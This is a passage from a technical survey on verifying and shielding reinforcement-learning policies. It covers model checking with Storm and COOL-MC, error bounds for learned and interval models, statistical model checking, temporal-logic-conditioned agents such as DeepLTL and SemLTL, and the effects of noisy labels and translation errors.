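times, up to a constant factor. H is the number of steps within which a dangerous action reveals itself, and ε′ must be smaller than the risk budget of one step. With 100 states, 4 actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 900 million tries of each action in each state. The guarantee doesn't cover the time before then. In their experiments on small environments, the shields met the required safety level in almost all cases with far less data than such a bound suggests, while the safety of other methods, including three based on cost limits, varied more.

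Other methods learn the risk of each action directly, without a model. *ProSh* (2025) does this with a backup critic, a learned estimate of the risk under a backup policy. Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

For environments with images or continuous movement, Goodall and Belardinelli combine their shield with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to simulate the environment with a neural network. Before each action, the shield simulates several continuations and counts how many break the rule. In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes a DFA with 31 states to track. The network learned to predict violations from its own memory, without receiving the DFA's state as input. The agent scored higher than two other safe learning methods and had a low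 rate of violations. Goodall and Belardinelli also report fewer violations with good returns in Safety Gym, where the agent controlled simulated robots from camera images. The guarantees for small environments apply to these tasks only if the network's simulation is accurate enough.

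## What does model checking establish about a learned policy?

Unlike a shield, which filters actions while the agent runs, model checking examines a finished policy. It computes the probability that a run under that policy satisfies a temporal formula, given a model of the environment. PRISM and Storm are widely used programs for checking probabilistic models.

Users often state a requirement with a limit on the probability. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), for example, `P≥0.99 (¬collision U goal)` means that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches the goal without colliding on the way.

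### From a policy to a Markov chain

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy fixes that choice, the result is a Markov chain, in which every state has a single distribution over next states. If the policy chooses at random, the chain combines its probabilities with those of the MDP:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a)

*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses this construction for policies that run on quantum circuits.

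If the policy depends on the whole history, the chain needs a state for every history, as *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) defines it, and there are infinitely many histories. A regular policy for an RDP avoids this because it needs only the automaton state. The chain's states are then the product states, combined with the state of the formula's own automaton if the formula needs memory.

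For example, take the robot from the previous section, which must not enter the restricted area at the bottom of the ramp before it has permission. Suppose it has learned the following policy. In the hall, it goes to the desk or to the ramp with probability 0.5 each. At the desk, it keeps asking for permission, and each request succeeds with probability 0.6. On the ramp, it clears some litter and backs up, and it slips into the restricted area with probability 0.1. The chain has five states:

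| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| Hall | Desk (0.5), ramp (0.5) |
| Desk | Permit (0.6), desk (0.4) |
| Ramp | Hall (0.9), violation (0.1) |
| Permit | Permit (1) |
| Violation | Violation (1) |

Let x be the probability of satisfying `¬entry U permission` from each state. It is 1 for "permit" and 0 for "violation". For every other state, it is the average over the next states:

- x(hall) = 0.5 · x(desk) + 0.5 · x(ramp)
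- x(desk) = 0.6 + 0.4 · x(desk)
- x(ramp) = 0.9 · x(hall)

The second equation gives x(desk) = 1. Substituting this and the third equation into the first gives x(hall) = 0.5 + 0.45 · x(hall), so x(hall) = 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909. A robot that starts in the hall breaks the rule with probability 1/11, about 9%.

The equations sometimes have more than one solution. If the policy always waited in the hall, the equation would be x(hall) = x(hall), which holds for any number. A model checker therefore first searches the graph for states that cannot reach the goal and sets their probabilities to 0. For formulas about infinite runs, it computes the probability of ending up in an accepting part of the product of the model and the formula's automaton.

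Real chains can have millions of states, and Storm usually solves their equations by repeated approximation. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, demonstrate this on a 22,469-state model of a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Storm calculates that the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314 at the default precision of one in a million, but 0.5815 when the precision is lowered to 0.1.

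A user can also check a policy against a formula that wasn't used to find it. For example, the best strategy for winning has a 0.77 probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives, compared with 0.91 for a strategy that aims only for the cherries.

### When the model was learned

The slip rate of 10% may be an estimate, and its error carries over to the computed probability. The usual measure of such errors is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If the true slip rate is 10.1%, the distance is 0.001.

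Suppose the model's distribution is within ε of the true one at every step. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that the probability of any property decided by the first H steps is then off by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

To see why, suppose the model and the real process run side by side. As long as they have agreed so far, their random choices can be linked so that they agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ, and two identical runs either both satisfy the formula or both violate it.

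With ε = 0.001 and H = 50, the first bound is 0.049 and the simpler one is 0.05. If the model checker computes a risk of 3%, the true risk is at most 8%. For rare events, the model must be far more accurate. To verify a risk of one in 10,000 over 50 steps, ε must be well below two in a million. Even for an ε of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.8 million samples of each action in each state, at 95% confidence and with only two possible outcomes per action.

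No tighter bound holds in general. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) compares a model in which the agent never leaves its state with one in which it leaves permanently with probability ε at each step. After H steps, the probabilities that the agent is still in that state are 1 and (1 − ε)ᴴ, which differ by exactly the first bound.

They apply the same reasoning to discounted returns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them right, the error in a policy's value is at most

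1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

An older bound, γε/(1 − γ)², puts no limit on how much the errors can add up. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, it allows an error of 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. The new bound is 83 for the same values.

In an RDP, ε must also cover mistakes in the automaton. Suppose a learner has merged icy and wet roads into one state with an average damage risk of 3.8%, as in the previous section. The true risk on an icy road is 20%, so ε is at least 0.162, and after only five steps the bound is 0.59.

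### Why the bound fails for unlimited runs

At ε = 0.001, the first bound reaches 0.63 after 1,000 steps and approaches 1 as H grows. The actual error can be just as large. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of three states that differ by at most ε at each step but reach a goal with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. One such process stays in its current state with probability 0.999 at each step. When it leaves, it goes to a trap from the first state, to the goal from the third, and to either with equal probability from the second.

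They also describe a condition under which unlimited runs cause no such trouble. If the model and reality agree on which states can never reach the goal, the error is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the run reaches either the goal or one of those states. For the robot in the hall, this number satisfies equations like those above, such as

n(hall) = 1 + 0.5 · n(desk) + 0.5 · n(ramp)

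and comes to about 4.2. With ε = 0.001, the computed 0.909 is therefore off by at most 0.0042, although there is no limit on how long a run may last. The condition fails for `G safe` if the model omits an exit with a probability of one in a million, because a violation is then reachable in reality and unreachable in the model.

### Worst-case answers from intervals

Subtracting the possible error from the computed probability gives a safe lower bound. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) plots such a bound against the horizon, and it eventually falls to zero. The alternative is to assume the worst case at each step of the calculation.

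An interval MDP gives every transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the probabilities within these bounds that make the policy perform as badly as possible. Robust value iteration computes what the policy can guarantee against this opponent. At each state, it gives the worst next state as much probability as the bounds allow, then the second worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that PRISM and Storm both implement this method.

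For a slip rate of p, the robot's equations give x(hall) = 1/(1 + p). If p is between 0.05 and 0.15, the probability that the robot gets permission before entering is between 0.87 and 0.95.

In the orchard game, small intervals have a large effect. When Volk and colleagues widened the probability of each side of the die from 1/6 to the interval from 5/36 to 7/36, the highest achievable winning probability became 0.43 in the worst case and 0.80 in the best case. These values are still informative, whereas the bound based on the expected number of steps is not, because it exceeds 1 when each roll can be off by 1/12 in total variation and a game lasts about 21 rounds. The worst case is also somewhat pessimistic, because it allows the die to be loaded differently in each situation, which is impossible for a real die.

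The intervals can come from data. The standard method, described in *What Are the Odds?* (2024), divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among all transitions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. All intervals are then correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 transitions, 1,000 samples of each action and δ = 0.05, every interval extends 0.064 to either side of the estimate. A transition that occurred in 5% of the samples therefore gets an interval that includes 0.

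A probability interval that includes 0 can completely change the guarantee. Suppose the robot's request for permission succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The exact value doesn't affect the probability of eventually getting permission, because the robot asks until it succeeds. But if the interval runs from 0 to 0.7, the worst case is 0. The robot then asks forever once it reaches the desk, and the guaranteed probability of getting permission drops to 0.

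*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a positive lower bound or is impossible. Nature, the opponent that sets the probabilities within their intervals, can't remove a transition from a stable model. The automata that work for ordinary MDPs therefore still work, and checking a formula reduces to computing the probability of reaching certain states. In an unstable model, nature can change which states are reachable, so the problem becomes a game. It must then be possible to resolve a nondeterministic automaton's choices from the past alone, even when nature reacts to them.

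### Checking a policy without a model

If there is no model, one can run the policy many times and count how often the formula holds. This is statistical model checking. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) gives the required number of independent runs for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 18,445 runs. The number doesn't depend on the size of the environment, and the policy can be any neural network. But an estimate ten times as precise needs a hundred times as many runs.

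The formula gives a loose bound when violations are rare. After 3,000 runs without a violation, it shows only that the violation rate is below about 2.5%. Calculating the probability directly gives a tighter bound. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no violation would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this exact calculation to any number of violations. It is also useful for learned interval MDPs, because its lower bound is positive for every transition that occurred at least once.

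Simulated runs have to stop, which is a problem for formulas such as `G F A` ("visit A again and again"). Perez and colleagues' method stops each run after T steps, where T is their recurrence time, by which a run has probably settled. The tester then judges the run by the states it is circulating among. Stopping early and using a limited number of runs each add an error of at most ε, so a total error of at most 0.01 requires an ε of 0.005 and 73,778 runs. As with their learning algorithm, the user has to supply T.

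These numbers apply only to the conditions of the test runs. Suppose a delivery company tests a driving policy 3,000 times in summer and records no damage. The test supports a damage rate below 0.001 in summer, but it does not measure the risk on icy roads, which is 20% in the earlier example. If one winter drive in ten is on ice, the icy drives alone bring the winter damage rate to 2%. More summer tests would narrow the confidence interval for summer driving but still would not measure the risk on ice. The same problem arises if people behave differently around the deployed robot than they did in the test, or if someone retrains the policy afterwards.

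### Published results for neural policies

A model checker can verify how a neural network behaves in a finite model without analysing the network's internals. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects the model checker Storm to trained policies. The tool starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action and adds the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until the Markov chain is complete, so the chain contains only states that the policy can reach.

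The table shows some of their results, together with a 2026 application to bridge maintenance:

| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | Probability of falling into the water | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | Probability of running out of fuel | 0 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | Probability of completing two jobs | 1 |
| Smart grid | 271 | 40 | Probability of a blackout within 1,000 steps | 0.02 |
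| Three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | Probability that a bridge fails within 20 years | 0.0355 |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | Expected time until a collision | 546 |

On the frozen lake, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, so the task involves some risk. The collision task was close to the limit of Gross and colleagues' laptop, which had 8 GB of memory. Building the chain took 65 minutes and checking it took about five. On a 12 × 12 grid, with a chain of almost three million states, the check failed. Fixing the policy still reduced the memory needed. On a 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP, which has 119 million transitions, but could check the policy's chain, which has 29 million.

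In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons to choose the yearly maintenance of three bridges on a shared budget. Under the network's policy, the probability of failure is 3.55%, which meets the 5% limit, and a bridge reaches critical condition with probability 11.9%. Storm computed that the best possible policy never lets a bridge fail, so the 3.55% risk was avoidable. These numbers describe one trained network, and another training run could produce a better or worse one.

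Verification can also guide the construction of a policy. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave two large language models a formal model of the environment and the property to satisfy, and had them write the weights of small policy networks without training. In all 18 runs on three environments, the first network reached the best possible probability for the property. Four of the six policies written for a transporter with two jobs also completed three jobs with probability 1.

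A harder requirement concerned a fuel reserve and used the "until" operator. All six runs produced a policy that met it. In one run, the language model first corrected the network on a set of recommended actions. This raised the share of states with a correct action to 98.4%, but the policy then violated the requirement. After one round of feedback from Storm, it met the requirement again. A policy with high average accuracy can still violate a requirement, because one wrong action in a state it often visits can be enough.

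COOL-MC accepts only policies without memory, so for an RDP the model has to include the automaton state. If the network picks an unavailable action, the tool replaces it with the first available one in alphabetical order. The result therefore holds for the network together with this rule, and applies to the deployed system only if that system follows the same rule.

### The model, the labels and the formula

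A verified probability is a mathematical fact about a model, and it applies to the real world only if three premises hold. The first is that the model is accurate. In the bridge study, Gross made up many of the deterioration rates and warns against taking the absolute numbers at face value. The model also assumes that the policy is given each bridge's true condition, although inspectors' ratings can differ by several points on the ten-point scale. The original tool assumes no formal relation between the training environment and the verification model, so the user has to make sure that they match.

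The labelling function must also be correct. The formula `¬entry U permission` depends on the label `permission`, which a sensor or radio message sets in deployment. Suppose 2% of the permissions the robot registers are errors, and it enters the area after each of them. The model checker counts these runs as correct, so it computes a 9.1% rate of unauthorised entry when the true rate is 10.9%, even if every transition probability in the model is exact.

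Finally, the formula has to express what people want. The bridge formula covers only 20 years, so a policy can satisfy it and still leave all three bridges about to collapse when the period ends. To test whether the network had learned to neglect maintenance towards the end, Gross changed its input so that it always appeared to be in the last four years. The probability of failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. The original check could not have revealed this weakness.

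## How much carries over to neural networks and large environments?

Most of the learning guarantees so far assume a table with one entry for every state and action. An agent that acts on camera images can't have such a table. There are about 10¹²³³ possible images of even 64 × 64 black or white pixels, so a sample bound that grows with the number of states is useless. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which estimates values or picks actions even for observations it has never received.

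The automaton stays the same. A small program tracks its current state outside the network and passes that state to the network as an extra input. If the formula is known and the labels are correct, the agent has an exact record of everything in the history that matters to the formula, no matter how large the environment is.

The convergence and PAC guarantees generally do not carry over to neural networks. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that each update changes only one table entry, but an update to a network's weights also changes its estimates for other states. Most of the systems below use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts a policy network in small steps towards actions that did better than expected. PPO can settle on a poor policy, so the evidence for these systems comes from tests. If the model is small enough, a model checker can also verify the finished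 policy.

### One policy for many formulas

A product MDP is tied to one formula, so a warehouse robot that has to fetch different items tomorrow needs a new automaton and new training. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a single policy that can follow formulas it has never been given before.

They describe every path through an automaton as a reach-avoid sequence, in which each step lists labels to reach and labels to avoid. For `¬red U (green ∧ F blue)`, the first step is "reach green, avoid red" and the second is "reach blue".

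The agent trains on random sequences instead of formulas. It gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for reaching a label it should avoid. The sequences get longer as the agent improves. The policy network receives the agent's observation and an encoding of the whole remaining sequence. A value network estimates the return for any observation and sequence.

When the trained agent gets a new formula, it does the following:

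1. It builds a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton for the formula.
2. It lists every path from the current automaton state to a cycle through an accepting state, and turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence.
3. It follows the sequence that the value network rates highest from its current position.
4. When the automaton state changes, it repeats steps 2 and 3.

For example, an agent can satisfy `(F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue` by reaching either green or yellow without ever entering blue. If a blue zone blocks the way to green, the value network should assign a higher value to the yellow path.

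Jackermeier and Abate tested this in three environments, with 15 million training steps in each. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with letters in random places. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot steers between coloured zones, and in FlatWorld the zones can overlap. They compared DeepLTL with two earlier methods. LTL2Action gives the network the formula itself and simplifies it after each relevant event. GCRL-LTL learns to reach individual goals and plans a route through the automaton. These are the average success rates on the more complex finite tasks:

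| Environment | Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 5 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| ZoneEnv | 6 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| FlatWorld | 5 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

DeepLTL was also faster, needing about 227 steps per task in ZoneEnv compared with 347 for GCRL-LTL, which pursues each goal without accounting for the next. On tasks such as `G F blue ∧ G F green`, DeepLTL completed more rounds per episode than GCRL-LTL in all three environments. Since every episode ends, these counts don't show that the agent would keep completing rounds forever.

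One theoretical result survives in a limited form. If only visits to accepting states are discounted, the policy with the highest return loses at most

2 · ln(1/γ) · O

in satisfaction probability, where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits in failed runs under any policy. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the loss is at most 0.10. But PPO may not find the policy with the highest return. Jackermeier and Abate also discounted every step in their experiments, because they wanted fast solutions, and the bound doesn't cover that reward.

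Success on unseen formulas depends heavily on which formulas are tested. On four harder ZoneEnv formulas in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), DeepLTL's success rate averaged 0.09, compared with 0.95 for a newer method, GenZ-LTL. According to *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025), one weakness of DeepLTL is that it treats every combination of facts as a separate goal, so a policy that can reach `a` and can reach `b` still has to learn `a ∧ b` from scratch. The paper proposes giving the network the Boolean formula for each step instead of a list of combinations.

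### Automata too large to build in full

DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list its paths before the agent acts. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) avoid both steps in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*. Their method, SemLTL, uses a translation that labels each automaton state with a formula for what remains to be done. For goals that recur forever, a second formula tracks the current round. The program can compute the next state from these formulas when an event occurs, so it builds only the states that the agent reaches.

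The network receives the observation and a list of numbers that describe the current state's formulas. Some of these numbers are based on "trueness", a rough measure of how easy a formula is to satisfy. The program computes trueness by replacing each temporal part of the formula with a yes/no variable and finding the share of assignments that make the result true. `F red ∧ F G yellow` has two variables, and one of the four assignments works, so its trueness is 0.25. Once the robot has reached red, only `F G yellow` remains, with a trueness of 0.5. The network receives the change in trueness for each label, here +0.25 for red and 0 for yellow, which indicates that red is the useful label now.

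Trueness doesn't account for what comes later, so other numbers indicate which labels will matter after each possible next label. Abate and colleagues show why these are needed with a robot that must pick up a parcel and then a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task. The tools are in different rooms, each room has a parcel, and one-way conveyor belts prevent the robot from leaving the room it enters. A robot that considers only "get a parcel" picks the right room half the time. SemLTL learned to pick the right room every time, but succeeded only 50% of the time without the numbers about later labels.

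SemLTL's network selects each action directly from the current state's description, instead of comparing complete paths as DeepLTL does. Where the automaton allows a guess, such as "from now on, always yellow", the network also selects when to make it.

Here are the success rates in LetterWorld for formulas of increasing size. "Time-out" means the agent had not chosen its first action after 600 seconds.

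| Task | Automaton states | States SemLTL built | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks from earlier work | 9 | 4.1 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Alternative routes, each step with its own label to avoid | 233 | 5.4 | 0.57 | time-out | 0.99 |
| Reactions to trigger events | 300 | 2.8 | 0.74 | time-out | 1.00 |
| Alternative routes, one label to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 6.8 | 0.12 | time-out | 0.91 |

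SemLTL succeeds no more often than DeepLTL on small formulas, but it saves a great deal of work on large ones because an agent usually passes through only a few of the automaton's states. DeepLTL also timed out on a family of infinite tasks whose automata averaged only 38 states, since even a small automaton can have a huge number of paths. In a harder version of ZoneEnv with eight colours, SemLTL's success rate fell to 0.79 on the tasks with one label to avoid throughout.

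### Goals for continuous signals

In LTL a fact is either true or false, so a robot that stays a centimetre inside its boundary does as well as one that stays in the middle. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with real-valued signals and gives each run a score, called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. Temporal operators can also have time limits, so `F[0,30] home` means "home within 30 time units".

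The score follows a few rules:

- `x > c` scores x − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose a cart's position is 0, 2, 4, 5 and then 1, and the formula is `F (x > 3) ∧ G (−6 < x < 6)`. The first part scores 5 − 3 = 2. The second scores 1, because the cart came within 1 of the boundary. The whole formula takes the lower score, 1, so it would remain true if every position were off by slightly less than 1.

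Using robustness as a reward requires memory, because robustness depends on the history. When the cart is back at position 1, its score depends on how far out it went earlier, which can't be determined from its current position. Reward machines can supply this memory.

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL formulas as the events that move a reward machine from one state to the next. In one task, a cart with a pole balanced on it must go to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stay there. It earns 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some training runs got stuck at A, where the cart collected 2 per step and never risked the trip. A second reward machine therefore ended the episode if

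`F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)`

was true, meaning that the cart had spent 300 steps in a row on the left, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000. Without it, some stayed at about 800.

In another task, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, the agent's reward averaged 0.98 over five training runs, compared with 0.20 for plain PPO. One success and four failures would give an average of about 0.20. On a 7 × 7 grid, both methods scored 0.97. The STL formulas in this task express little more than "has the key" and "has opened the door", so the benefit probably comes from the reward machine rather than STL.

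*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) instead derives the reward machine from the STL formula. Deadlines make this difficult because an ordinary automaton has no clock. If the cart must return to the centre within 30 steps of every visit to a target, each visit starts a new deadline while earlier ones may still be running. The derived machine keeps one clock reading for each open deadline, along with probabilities for which state the automaton is in. These probabilities come from treating the signal as slightly noisy. Near the edge of a region, the cart counts as partly inside, so the agent earns more reward by staying well within it.

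They prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A return of 1 requires the full reward at every step. A cart that starts at 0 and must first reach x > 3 can't achieve this, because the automaton isn't in an accepting location until the cart gets there. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the tasks in their experiments.

In those experiments, a cart and four simulated robot arms or hands had to move one position signal above 3 and then below −3 while keeping it between −6 and 6. The highest possible robustness is 1.5, achieved by turning around at 4.5 and −4.5. Bozkurt and colleagues compared their method with agents that used the robustness score as their reward and either received up to 500 past signal values or had a recurrent network. Within 400,000 steps, their method satisfied the formula in nearly every test run. The other agents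 matched it in only one of the five environments. With an added 30-step deadline for returning to the centre, the other agents' performance dropped substantially, while Bozkurt and colleagues' method remained at or near the optimum. Since the other agents also had a different reward, the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from better memory.

The list has room for 50 entries. If a formula has more than 50 deadlines open at once, the machine drops the new ones and treats them as broken.

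### When a detector supplies the labels

DeepLTL and SemLTL assume a correct labelling function. With camera images, a trained detector has to produce the labels, and one wrong label can put the automaton in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. If each step's labels are right with probability p, independently of the other steps, the chance of no error in n steps is pⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | No error in 100 steps | No error in 500 steps |
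|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% |

Rare events make this worse. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider a grid of 108 cells with two coffee machines. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. Among 10,800 readings spread evenly over the cells, it correctly reports coffee 198 times and falsely reports it 106 times. A report of coffee is therefore correct only 65% of the time. For an office that occupies a single cell, the figure is 48%.

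The table can also be too pessimistic, because many wrong labels don't change the automaton's state, and others, like the coffee robot's missed request, delay the agent by only a few steps.

Errors also tend to repeat. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't tell gold from worthless pyrite. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to a certain cell containing gold. If it treats each dig there as independent evidence, its belief that it has gold after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The true probability is still 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. In training, robots that updated their beliefs this way kept digging in the same cell.

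### Remedies for wrong labels

Li and colleagues skip the labels and train a network to predict the automaton state directly from the whole history. Such a network can learn that digging ten times in one cell is no better than digging once. They tested it on the gold task, two grid worlds with images, and a simulated robot car. In all of them it performed almost as well as an agent with perfect labels, while agents with memory but no reward machine made little progress.

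Simpler methods sometimes failed. In a driving task where the agent couldn't see the traffic light while reversing, an agent that treated the detector's best guess as fact learned to reverse through red lights. In a cleaning task, an agent that treated its guesses as independent often stayed outside the kitchen while its belief that the kitchen was clean kept growing.

Direct prediction replaces the automaton's exact memory with a learned estimate, and its training data must include the true automaton states. The predictor also works for only one reward machine, so it can't simply be added to a policy that has to follow new formulas. A general detector is more flexible. In the driving task, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled images from text descriptions almost as well as a detector trained on the task.

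*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) trains the detector without labelled images. For each image, the detector gives a probability for every label. The formula's automaton uses these probabilities to predict the reward, and training adjusts the detector to bring the prediction closer to the actual reward. If the agent earns a reward for "egg, then pickaxe, then door", its images must have contained these three things in that order. A single formula may leave the labels ambiguous. For example, "visit the egg and the pickaxe in any order" fits the rewards equally well if the detector swaps the two. Training on 10,000 formulas resolves most such ambiguities.

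They tested the method on formulas that were longer than those in training or had more parts. These are the average returns when a success earns 1 and a violation −1:

| Task | Learned labels | True labels | Earlier method without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid world, longer sequences, one label to avoid | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| FlatWorld, longer sequences | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.805 |
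| FlatWorld, more parallel sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |

In FlatWorld, the detector's accuracy was above 95% but never reached 100%, because it is hard to tell from an image whether the agent is just inside a zone. These errors did far less harm than independent errors would, probably because the agent soon moves further in. When FlatWorld tasks included a label to avoid, every method failed, even with true labels, so the detector wasn't the main obstacle in those tasks.

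The labels in these tests only describe where the agent is, and exactly one holds at a time. The rewards during training also come from the true labels, so someone or something must still judge correctly whether each run succeeded. The method of Parac and colleagues, which also learns the reward machine, similarly requires error-free information about when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal. It did about as well as agents with hand-written reward machines and better than recurrent networks.

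### From language to formulas

Most people would rather give instructions in English than in LTL. Jackermeier and Abate cite two studies from 2023 as evidence that programs can translate many natural-language instructions into formal languages, but give no accuracy figures. Jackermeier and Abate, Abate and colleagues, and Pannacci and colleagues all start their tests from formulas, so the success rates above don't account for translation errors. If a translator were right 90% of the time and the policy then succeeded 93% of the time, the robot would carry out about 84% of instructions as intended.

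A wrong translation can look convincing. "Don't enter until you have permission" could become `¬entry U permission`, which lacks the clause for the case where permission never arrives. Similarly, "get the mail, then coffee" could become `F mail ∧ F coffee`, which leaves out the order. The automaton tracks the wrong formula as exactly as the right one, so neither a high success rate nor a model checker reveals the mistake.

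### Full regular decision processes

In most of the systems above, the history matters only for the reward. A learner for a full RDP must also find the automaton that governs the transitions. Researchers have tested S3M, Ronca and colleagues' guided learner, RegORL and TCIRL on small sets of discrete observations. None of these experiments shows a full RDP learner working with images or other high-dimensional observations.

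S3M, the guided learner and RegORL are hard to apply to camera images because they count how often the same observations recur, and two images are almost never identical. A detector could turn images into a few labels that do recur, but if it sometimes misses rain, two drives with the same recorded weather may take place on an icy road and a dry one. The recorded labels then no longer determine the automaton state, and the learner faces a POMDP instead of an RDP. TCIRL relies less on counting, but it needs reliable markers for each phase, which a detector would also have to supply. Recurrent networks and learned simulators such as DreamerV3 can work from images, but they don't produce an explicit automaton, so the guarantees for RDP learners don't apply to them.
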